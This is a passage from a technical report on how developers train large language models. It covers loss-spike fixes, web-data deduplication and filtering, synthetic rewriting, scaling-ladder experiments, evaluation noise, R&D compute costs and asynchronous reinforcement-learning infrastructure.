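Published advice also doesn't transfer reliably from one model to another. Yandex's engineers first tried a penalty on router scores and DeepSeek's older method of adjusting biases, but neither stopped the spike. Clamping values inside the experts lowered benchmark scores, although DeepSeek says a similar clamp stabilized V4 without hurting performance. Extra gates on the normalization layers worked only when combined with other changes, one of which lowered benchmark scores while the other slowed training by about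 5 per cent. The engineers finally applied z-loss to the experts' outputs, which stopped the spike with no measurable harm. They found this fix by testing, and another capable team with enough compute could have done the same.

Warning signs are just as hard to interpret. *MSign* and Marin both found large gradients before spikes, but in K2-Horizon's largest model the gradients gave no useful signal until the last ten steps. Some developers track the similarity between the router's weights for different experts, which is supposed to mean that the experts are becoming redundant. Huang and colleagues show that this measure can mislead, since it was near 0 in one healthy public model and about 0.5 in another that spread its tokens just as widely. Their own monitor of attention updates detected a fault about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, but they had planted the fault and knew where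 to look.

Software is taking over some of this work. K2-Horizon's monitor checks the loss every 30 minutes and restarts the run if the loss is above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 for at least one of them. Those thresholds suit only that run. The engineers set no limit on repeated restarts because they take repeated failures from the same checkpoint as a sign that a person should decide how far to go back. The newly formed team in *No Second Run* used AI agents to search more than 130 versions of its code and 106 settings. The team resolved five faults in about a month, though it would have expected this to take months. But the worst layer became badly unbalanced again later in the main run, so the diagnosis was incomplete.

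Knowing how to cure instabilities would matter less if new architectures were reliably stable. Kimi K2's clean run in 2025 suggests they can be, and four of K2-Horizon's six models needed few rollbacks. But its largest model needed 40, and DeepSeek and Yandex also had to find new fixes in 2026. Teams that could respond usually lost little training. The deepest rollback of K2-Horizon's largest model discarded about 140 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining total. A late failure that nobody could repair would waste far more of the training run.

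A developer that copies a proven architecture at a similar size also gets many of the fixes for instability. If it tries to get ahead with a new attention design or optimizer, fewer of those fixes apply, and it has to diagnose faults that nobody has described yet.

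## Building the training data

A developer that copies another's architecture still needs trillions of tokens of text to train it on, and a weight file doesn't include them. Much of the raw material is free. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes regular snapshots of the web that anyone can download. But most of what it collects is duplicated, garbled or worthless, so developers keep only a small part.

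### From crawl to training file

Reflection started Beam's training data with 245 billion web pages, some from Common Crawl and some from companies that supply their own crawls. A page arrives as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, advertisements and formatting codes, so a program called a parser has to extract it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, open-source parsers often corrupt or drop equations and code, but Reflection's own parser preserves them.

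The software then computed a short fingerprint of each page's text and kept one page per fingerprint, which left 97 billion documents. Small classifiers (programs that sort or score text) divided these into mathematics, code, other science and engineering (STEM), general English and non-English, so that each group could have its own filters.

Fingerprints miss near-copies, such as a press release that appears on many sites under different headers. Checking every pair among 97 billion documents would take nearly 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so Reflection used a common shortcut called MinHash. The software breaks each document into short, overlapping runs of tokens and computes a signature from them. Documents that share many runs tend to get matching signatures, so the software compares only documents whose signatures match.

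Reflection then filtered the pages in two rounds, the first using simple rules, such as a minimum length, and the second using classifiers trained to judge quality. The table leaves out non-English pages, which Reflection processed separately.

| Trillions of tokens left | Technical pages (maths, code, STEM) | Other English pages |
|---|---|---|
| After sorting by subject | 10.2 | 100.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 5.7 | 47.0 |
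| After simple rules | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| After quality classifiers | 3.1 | 6.7 |

Reflection thus kept about 30 per cent of the technical text at this point and 7 per cent of the rest.

For PDFs, a model first has to read the text from an image of each page. Reflection's engineers ran into problems at this step that were easy to fix but hard to foresee. The model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, especially on blank or faded pages, so they built a detector that caught 99.3 per cent of the severe cases. An image more than 200 times as long as it is wide would also crash any batch that included it.

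The corpus had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, including PDFs, source code and non-English pages. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens by repeating the text it valued most. On average, Reflection used each code token 2.3 times and each STEM token 2.1 times, but it used only about 70 per cent of the non-English web text. Its engineers sorted English pages into twenty quality tiers, dropped the bottom eleven and repeated the best of the rest about twice. This took roughly 10 per cent less compute than equal repetition would have needed for the same result.

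Reflection took the idea for that schedule from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* set a limit of seven repeats. Reflection still had to run its own trials to set its numbers, and those trials didn't settle how many tiers to keep. The best number rose from three in the smallest trial models to six in the largest, so the engineers guessed that a full-sized model would do better with more and chose nine.

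Developers also have to remove test questions from the training data, or the model's scores will partly reflect memory. Reflection deleted any document that contained at least 30 per cent of a test item's distinct 13-token sequences. A 112-token question has 100 such sequences, so Reflection would delete a document containing 30 of them, even if the question was only a small part of a long web page.

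The last step is packing. The software joins the documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cuts the result into sequences of 16,384 tokens. Beam's training data has about 1.45 billion of these sequences. During training, a token can draw only on earlier tokens from its own document. A very long document could fill several batches in a row, which caused periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradients, so Reflection split long documents and scattered the pieces. It wrote the whole dataset to storage in its final order and checked it before training began. This check guards against faults like Marin's poor shuffle, which Marin's engineers discovered only after 190,000 steps.

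### Choosing the filters

Every filter discards some good text along with the bad. To compare filters, Reflection had a language model score a sample of documents from 0 to 4 and calculated each filter's efficiency:

e(F) = (mean score of the text kept − mean score before filtering) / share of tokens removed

Suppose a pool of text has a mean score of 2.0. Filter A removes 10 per cent of the tokens, with a mean score of 0.2, which raises the mean of the rest to 2.2. Its efficiency, the gain in mean score divided by the share of tokens removed, is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.0. Filter B removes 40 per cent, with a mean score of 1.1, which raises the mean of the rest to 2.6. Its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Filter B leaves higher-scoring text, but filter A raises the mean more per token removed. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

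Reflection added rules one at a time and stopped when no remaining rule was worth the tokens it would take. The scores are only as good as the language model's instructions, which Reflection's engineers wrote by hand for each subject.

Many developers instead begin with a standard set of filtering rules that DeepMind published in 2021 with a dataset called MassiveWeb. Reflection tested those rules, at their usual thresholds, on the technical web text it had chosen for Beam. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each of the three technical groups, a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 per cent of Beam's unique text.

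Rules of this type reject pages with too many symbols or too few letters. They suit ordinary prose, but a page of equations or code can easily fail them. The thresholds therefore reflect a judgement about what a good page looks like, and a newcomer who runs the public code adopts that judgement without realising it. The only sign of a problem might be a model that is weaker at mathematics than it should be.

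Reflection ran the test only on text that had already passed its own filters, and it doesn't report comparing models trained with and without the standard rules. Developers can also get the missing kinds of text from other sources. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used similar rules on their web pages but added separately prepared collections of mathematical pages, code and scientific PDFs. Now that Reflection has published the result, other developers can avoid the mistake.

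Public quality classifiers also worked poorly for Reflection's purpose. On a small set of pages that its engineers had labelled by hand, the classifier from DCLM, an open web dataset, ranked a good page above a bad one 65 per cent of the time. The classifier from FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from the company Hugging Face, managed 52 per cent, where chance would give 50. Reflection's own reached 91 per cent. The test was hard for FineWeb-Edu's classifier because the engineers had picked difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, and that classifier scores pages for educational value rather than general quality.

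When Reflection used its own labels to train a classifier of the same simple type as DCLM's, the figure rose from 65 to 75 per cent. Better labels therefore explain part of the improvement, and a better classifier explains the rest. In trials with small models, a developer using DCLM's ranking would have needed about 1.35 times as much compute as one using Reflection's to reach the same loss on general web text.

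### Rewritten, licensed and commissioned text

Good web text is limited, so developers use language models to produce more training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of synthetic text: existing web pages that a model has rephrased, and textbook-style text that a model writes from scratch.

The form of the rewrite matters a lot. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote pages from FineWeb in a dozen ways. For each, they trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best of the unrewritten datasets, gave an average of 13.8. The average was 15.3 when pages were turned into mathematical word problems with worked solutions, 14.8 when they were turned into tables with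 a question, and 13.1 when they were paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia.

A bigger rewriting model didn't help. Rewrites by a model with 27 billion weights scored 14.8, while those by a model with 1 billion scored 15.3. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, also found little benefit from using models with more than 3 billion weights for rewriting. Models of that size are free to download and cheap to run. Niklaus and colleagues have released their prompts, their code and 486 billion tokens of rewritten text, so this know-how is now largely written down, at least for small models.

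The rewriting model doesn't have to be better than the model being trained either. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tested models trained on rewrites of their own pretraining data, made by a model of the same size. These models beat the best models trained on the natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion weights.

Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team were able to replace a dataset because its method had been published. SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematical web pages, had worked well in their tests, but its licence was restricted because its makers had used Meta's Llama models. They ran the same prompt on similar pages with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and got 5.6 billion tokens. In a short training test, the new text raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original.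 Both gains are measured from the model's score before the extra training, so ordinary web text in the mixture may have contributed. Reflection also used several open models to rewrite and check Beam's midtraining data; in both cases, another developer's weights helped produce text for training a new model.

A developer can also hire another company to prepare its data. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data for Trinity Large, a model from the US company Arcee AI, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). It generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's models, and Trinity Large trained on a total of 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI's paper *BeyondWeb* argues that good synthetic data is difficult to make. The company has an interest in saying so, but the failed paraphrases in Niklaus and colleagues' tests support the claim. The Olmo team's results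 with NVIDIA's rewritten web pages also support it. The team kept the question-and-answer pairs and rejected four other kinds of rewritten text, which did worse than natural text.

Licensed text is harder for a competitor to obtain, because the competitor has to reach its own agreement with the owner. Reflection licensed advanced textbooks and used them as source material for midtraining problems and tutorials. Reflection doesn't say how much the textbooks improved Beam, so it's unclear whether a developer without them would be at a serious disadvantage.

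Developers also commission text from experts, such as programmers or doctors, who write problems and example answers. People can't write enough for pretraining. If a thousand experts each produced 1,300 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours, they would write 2.6 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what Beam trained on. But a small dataset can improve a model late in training. In a test on an earlier model, NVIDIA added 0.2 billion tokens of synthetic programming problems to the last stage of pretraining, and scores on three coding benchmarks rose by one to two points. Commissioned text is therefore more useful in midtraining and post-training, where experts may also write the tasks and grading rules for reinforcement learning.

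### What outsiders can download

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the open-source definition asks for. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, a standards organization, and requires enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative argues that when developers withhold both data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models.

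Some developers do publish their training data. In the introduction to its report, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Ettinger and colleagues released at least as much for Olmo 3. To build its corpus, Dolma 3, they started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and cut them to 9.7 billion by filtering and deduplication. Adding PDFs, code and other sources gave them a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of Beam's 13.7 trillion. They released the pool, the 5.9-trillion-token mixture they drew from it and the code for each step.

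The table compares the larger Olmo 3 base model (the model before post-training) with four open-weight models whose developers kept their training data private. The figures come from tests run by Ettinger and colleagues, who designed the first four groups to guide Olmo's development and held back MMLU Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions, as a check.

| Base model | Maths | Code | Science multiple choice | Open-ended questions | MMLU Pro |
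|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (public data) | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 53.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 59.5 | 42.4 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 58.9 |
| Seed 36B | 15.3 | 54.9 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 62.2 |

Olmo 3 was close to most of the other models in maths and ahead on open-ended questions, but behind in code, science and the held-out test. Seed's low maths score probably reflects the format of its answers, since it did slightly better than Olmo 3 on a separate maths test. Some of the gap may come from the amount of training rather than the quality of the data. Olmo 3 trained on fewer than 6 trillion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues say that the newer Qwen 3 used about six times as many.

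Dolma 3 is most lacking in code. It has 137 billion unique tokens of code, compared with 3.6 trillion in Beam's corpus. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dolma 3 includes only code chosen for its educational value, while Beam's total includes web pages about programming. Still, a developer using only Dolma 3 would have far less code to train on.

NVIDIA's public datasets help to fill that gap. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained mostly on open corpora, including NVIDIA's Nemotron data and Dolma 3. The team also copied the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes. It trained the model, which has 31.6 billion weights, on about 27 trillion tokens in seven weeks, using up to 512 GPUs. In the team's own tests, Soofi S had the best average coding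 scores of the 16 open base models compared, and overall it matched models that use several times as many weights per token. The averages leave out one group of benchmarks.

NVIDIA's own results with this kind of data are stronger. The base version of Nemotron 3 Super scored 75.7 on MMLU Pro, against 62.1 and 58.2 for two Chinese open-weight models of similar size. The model's lead on some other tests is less convincing, because NVIDIA built part of its synthetic data around them. For example, it took 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and generated millions of problems that use them. NVIDIA removed copies of the test questions from some of this data, but training on the same kind of problem can still raise a model's score.

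Public data is therefore good enough for a newcomer to train a competitive model of moderate size. The evidence doesn't show whether it is good enough for a frontier model. Pretraining Soofi S took about 15 per cent as much computation as pretraining Beam, and the developers of the strongest closed models don't publish comparable details of their data.

Some companies combine public data with their own. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that takes much of its English text and code from Nemotron and adds other languages from FineWeb2. SKT did more of the work itself for Korean, including building a system to read PDFs.

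Public corpora also go out of date. Dolma 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024, so a developer who wants newer pages has to wait for another release or process them itself. The Olmo team's published code makes this processing much easier, but the developer still has to check whether the old thresholds suit the new pages.

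## Small-scale experiments and internal evaluations

A developer usually trains its largest model only once. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 GPUs for weeks, so testing 100 choices of data, architecture and settings at full size would have taken years. Developers instead test each choice on small models and use the results to predict what will help the large one. The finished weights reflect the choices the developer made, but don't contain the test results or the methods for judging them.

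### The scaling ladder

Reflection tested changes to Beam on a "scaling ladder", a series of increasingly large models with the same ratio of width to depth. The models had from about 0.3 billion to 6 billion active weights (the ones a model uses for each token), compared with Beam's 23.4 billion. Each was trained on the same number of tokens per active weight, so a model twice as large trained on twice as much text and needed about four times the compute. If Beam also used that number of tokens per active weight, training the 6-billion model took about 7 per cent of the compute of the full run, and training a model with 0.5 billion active weights took about 0.05 per cent.

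The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the procedure. Engineers first train the current recipe, called the baseline, on every rung and measure its loss on text that they kept out of training. They then fit a curve to the results:

L = aC^b + c

C is the training compute and c is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative and sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

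Next they make one change to the recipe and train the rungs again. Suppose a changed model reaches loss L with compute C. Solving the curve for compute shows how much the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, and dividing by C gives the compute efficiency:

CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

In an invented example, the baseline's loss at one rung is 2.000, the floor is 1.500 and b is −0.1. A change lowers the loss to 1.995. The part above the floor falls by 1 per cent, from 0.500 to 0.495, so the compute efficiency is 0.99^(−10), or about 1.106. The baseline would have needed about 10.6 per cent more compute to match this loss, although the total loss fell by only 0.25 per cent.

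Two runs of the same recipe also differ slightly, because they start from different random weights. Reflection found that it could trust only changes in compute efficiency of more than 5 per cent, which in the example is a difference in loss of about 0.0024. The 10.6 per cent gain exceeds that threshold. A real gain of 3 per cent would be indistinguishable from chance, even though ten such gains would together improve efficiency by 34 per cent if they compounded fully.

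Reflection accepted a change if the gain was reliable across rungs and the change didn't make training less stable or lower scores on other tests. Testing on several rungs matters because the value of a change can depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard model with a new design, Untied-Grow. The fitted exponents were −0.1113 for the standard model and −0.1168 for Untied-Grow, with the same floor for both. This implies that Untied-Grow's compute efficiency relative to the standard model rises by about 12 per cent each time compute grows tenfold. A change with the opposite trend could help on the lower rungs but do harm in the full run.

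From time to time, Reflection's engineers bundled many proposed changes and trained a model with them at the next-largest rung. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. This step catches interactions between changes, such as when two changes that each save 10 per cent of compute fix the same weakness, so using both saves little more than using one. The engineers tested changes to data and number formats the same way as changes to the architecture. The final Beam base model matched its predicted loss.

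### Why small tests mislead

A small model trains on less text, so it can avoid repetition that the large model can't. Beam made an average of 2.3 passes through its 3.65 trillion tokens of code. A rung with one-fiftieth of Beam's training tokens would need only about 170 billion tokens of code, so it wouldn't have to repeat any. A very strict filter would then look better than it should, because the small model would never run short of text that passed the filter.

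To fix this, Reflection shrank the data in proportion to the training run. In this example, the rung would get only 73 billion tokens of code and would also go through them 2.3 times. Each rung included all the documents from the rung below, so engineers could compare rungs without also comparing different random samples.

Training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on the web dataset DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original won at one learning rate, and the other version won at a slightly higher one. The researchers explain this with a simplified account of a single training step, which changes the loss on held-out text by roughly:

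−ηg + ½η²h

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how well the data pushes the model in a useful direction, and h measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and h = 4, and dataset B has g = 0.9 and h = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss slightly more. At 0.2, B lowers it more, by 0.14 compared with 0.12 for A.

An engineer who tests every dataset at one standard learning rate may therefore reject the one that would do best after proper tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. The small models learn little, but their ranking of 23 datasets and filtering methods closely matched that of models with 1 billion weights tuned separately for each dataset (a rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers did not test larger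 models.

Some models are too small to be informative. Reflection found little signal below 0.5 billion active weights. Other problems appear only in the full run. Marin's engineers encountered loss spikes that their smooth trials had not predicted, and Hugging Face restarted the training of its 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that the only way to check whether the results of small experiments hold at a larger size is to train larger models.

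### How often small models choose correctly

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable small tests are. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random starts for each combination of dataset and size. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in small models also did so in models with 1 billion weights, judging by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

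Experiments on models with 150 million weights identified the better of two datasets about 80 per cent of the time, using roughly 2 per cent of the compute. Across the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets, that is about 60 errors, compared with 150 from guessing. For the same compute, fitting curves to results from several model sizes was no more accurate than ranking the datasets at one size. This does not necessarily count against ladders, because Magnusson and colleagues were predicting benchmark accuracy, which is harder to predict than the loss that Reflection measured.

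How well small models predicted the winner varied a lot between benchmarks. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, traced much of the variation to two properties:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / their mean

A benchmark's signal is the spread in scores between different models trained with similar compute. Its noise is the variation in one model's score across repeated tests near the end of training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the score of a model with 1 billion weights varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63 per cent of the variation between benchmarks in how often experiments with small models identified the right dataset.

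One way to raise the ratio is to measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. The usual unit is bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. If a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2^(−10), it scores 10/20 = 0.5. Lower scores are better. A small model that solves no problems can still improve on this measure. The table shows Heineman and colleagues' results from using models with 150 million weights to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

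| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct choices, usual score | Correct choices, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

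The maths results are less useful than they look. Heineman and colleagues define a correct choice using the same measure for both model sizes, so the 90 per cent means that small models predicted the larger models' bits per byte, not how many problems they would solve. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the number solved. With a probability measure, about 80 per cent of choices were correct for code, but the results on two maths benchmarks were little better than chance.

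*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach. The researchers fed models worked solutions and recorded details at each token, such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses. Using models of 4 million to 90 million weights, they ranked DataDecide's 25 datasets as accurately as ordinary testing did, with about 10,000 times less compute. They also ranked 18 finished models on hard reasoning tests, where a combination of their measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The worked solutions for the 18-model ranking came from three open-weight models, so another developer's weights can also help with experiments.

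These methods need suitable benchmarks. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes models for Portuguese, found that only three existing Portuguese benchmarks gave a reasonably clear signal, and only after a lot of training. A developer working on a language or skill that few others have tested may have to write its own tests first.

### Hyperparameter transfer

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The best values for a small model are usually wrong for a large one, and trying dozens of values at full size takes too much compute. Hyperparameter transfer means finding good values on small models and converting them for use in the large one.

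For width, the conversion follows from how a layer works. Each output of a layer with *n* inputs is a sum of *n* products. The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the width, so if the movements line up, the output shifts by about η × n. Doubling the width therefore doubles the shift unless the learning rate is halved. Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, a method from 2021, applies corrections of this kind throughout the model, so engineers can tune a narrow model and use the same basic settings for a wide one. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the method worked in later experiments but was sensitive to some details of the architecture.

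Large models also train for longer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the approach to the dimensions in its title and shows that the best settings for a short run don't suit a long one without adjustment. Reflection dealt with this by fitting a formula for the best peak learning rate:

η = K × N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

N is the number of active weights (excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size. The best learning rate falls by about half when the number of tokens increases tenfold, and doubles when the batch size quadruples. Reflection took the exponents for D and B from published research and fitted K and α to its own trials on the lower rungs.

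This probably explains why Beam's learning rate has nine significant figures. The number looks like the output of a formula, since no experiment could distinguish values that close together. A rival training a bigger model on more text would gain little from the number but could reuse the method, most of which was already public.

### Internal evaluations

Loss on held-out text is convenient to track during pretraining because it changes smoothly and needs no answer key. Reflection measured it on its own collections of code and web pages. But Patel and colleagues point out that models with nearly the same loss can differ sharply in what they can do, so developers also maintain suites of tasks to test models' abilities.

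Ettinger and colleagues describe how they built their evaluation suite for Olmo 3. They collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open-weight models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models in a similar order. They then moved a few by hand so that each group had one format. For small models, they used an easier suite scored in bits per byte. They removed benchmarks that were too noisy or left them out of the averages, and ran four others only after the model's release. Other developers' weights were useful here too, because the grouping relied on testing their models.

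A private test is informative only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Reflection checked its pretraining data for test questions by matching 13-token sequences, but this method misses reworded questions. For programming problems, Reflection therefore also used software that compares meanings, and had a language model judge whether a training solution would solve a test problem with only mechanical changes.

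Engineers still have to look at the results themselves. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) advises teams to reproduce other models' published scores before trusting their own test code, and to read samples of the output. If the test code fails to find the answer in a model's reply, it will mark a correct reply wrong. Reflection's engineers used loss spikes in small midtraining runs to choose which batches to inspect, then wrote new filters for the corrupted or badly formatted text they found.

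### Optimizing a public score

A developer that keeps choosing whatever raises one public score selects partly for luck. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the scores of models with 1 billion weights varied between random starts with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. If a developer compares 100 equally good recipes on a test with a standard deviation of 2 points and keeps the top scorer, the winner's score will on average be about 5 points too high, and that gain would disappear on a fresh test.

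Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, as NVIDIA did with concepts from HumanEval, or by entering a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, as Meta did with Llama 4. In either case the score becomes a poor guide to what the model can do, and the developer may choose the wrong training recipe for its next large run.

Ettinger and colleagues held back some benchmarks while developing Olmo 3, which allows a partial check for overfitting. On the maths tests used to guide development, Olmo 3 beat Marin's model by 12.6 points and Mistral Small 3.1 by 2.4. On the held-out maths test, it led Marin's model by only 2.9 points and trailed Mistral's by 5.7. That could be a sign of overfitting, but the tests cover different kinds of maths, and Olmo 3 trailed Gemma 3 by about a point on both the development and held-out tests.

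### The cost of experiments

At three companies with usable figures, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared company accounts and press reports with estimates of what each released model cost to train. The last column is the product of their figures.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
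|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for small experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The OpenAI total is uncertain because the research group Epoch AI built it from reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and had to assume how much of a multi-year research expense fell in that year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12 per cent without the company's video models.

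DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the final training run. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at these three companies, a run of that price would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute.

A developer that follows a proven recipe can use much less compute for testing. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used 276,480 GPU-hours on the main run, 115,200 on more than 100 experiments and 46,080 on the restart and debugging. The main run took 63 per cent of the total. The model was small, and its design started from Meta's Llama and Hugging Face's previous model. These figures also cover a single model, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent.

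Research on how to run experiments can take more compute than building a model. DataDecide used about 820,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice SmolLM3's total, although none of its models had more than about 1 billion weights. Magnusson and colleagues released all the models, so other developers don't have to repeat the work.

### What failed experiments are worth to a rival

Hugging Face's engineers complain that published research shows only what worked. In one of their own experiments, they let groups of attention heads share keys and values in a model with 32 heads, which saves memory when the model runs. Quality held up with 4, 8 or 16 sets of keys and values but fell with one or two. Someone with a finished model's weights can see how many sets it has, but not how few it could have used without losing quality.

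A rival that only wants to copy a model can manage without such records, because the model's design already includes the choices that worked. The records would help more in building a successor. If the rival had 100 ideas to test and the original developer had already rejected 60 of them, the rival could skip those 60 or test them last.

But a negative result may not hold for a different model. Wang and colleagues found that a small change in learning rate reversed the result of a comparison, and clamping values inside the experts lowered Yandex's scores although DeepSeek had found it harmless. A record of a failure is therefore much more useful if it includes the model size, data and settings.

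The history of which small tests correctly predicted a large run is probably the hardest part of the record to recreate. Any well-funded group can repeat a small test, but checking its prediction requires the large run as well. DataDecide provides such a history for models of up to 1 billion weights, but a similar one for models of Beam's size would take many full-sized runs.

Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees can give away algorithmic insights in casual conversation, and a remark like "we tried that and it didn't work" is enough to reveal a failed experiment. A rival with plenty of compute could also rediscover many of the failures, especially if AI agents run the tests.

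Nobody has measured how much companies behind the frontier save by following others. Denain and Wu reasoned that these companies should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as they expected, but Z.ai's was about the same, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

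## Infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) generates training data during the run, whereas pretraining uses data prepared in advance. A developer therefore also needs GPUs to run the model, isolated computers for it to work on, and a large supply of tasks with reliable graders. Beam's RL stage occupied about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. Both figures include downtime.

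### The training loop

A cycle starts with a task, such as a bug to fix in a code repository. The model makes several complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. During a rollout, the model writes text, uses a tool, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours. Its commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is deleted afterwards. A grader then gives the rollout a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

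Many developers use methods based on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares rollouts of the same task. In its simplest form, each rollout's advantage *A* is its reward *r* minus the average reward of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

G is the number of rollouts in the group. If one rollout in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The trainer makes the tokens in the successful rollout more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a task is useful only while the model solves it some but not all of the time.

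Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SKT used about 100,000 tasks in all, with 80 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task. That comes to roughly 1.6 million rollouts, about a fiftieth of the number in Beam's main run.

### Asynchronous training

Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but about 2 per cent took more than an hour. A random batch of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one that long. About one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. A synchronous system generates a batch, trains on it and only then starts the next one, so most of its GPUs would sit idle until the slowest rollout finished.

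Developers of long-running agents therefore use separate GPUs for generating and training, and run both at once. The trainer takes whichever groups of rollouts are complete while the generating GPUs keep working on the rest. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open-source RL system from RadixArk, explains how to tell whether generation and training are in balance by looking at the buffer where finished groups wait. If the buffer is always empty, the trainer is waiting for rollouts, and if it is always full, rollouts are going out of date before the trainer can use them.

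The best number of simultaneous rollouts changes during a run because it depends on the mix of tasks and how long they take. Reflection's engineers had to keep adjusting it, raising it when the trainer was short of data and lowering it when rollouts were getting too old.

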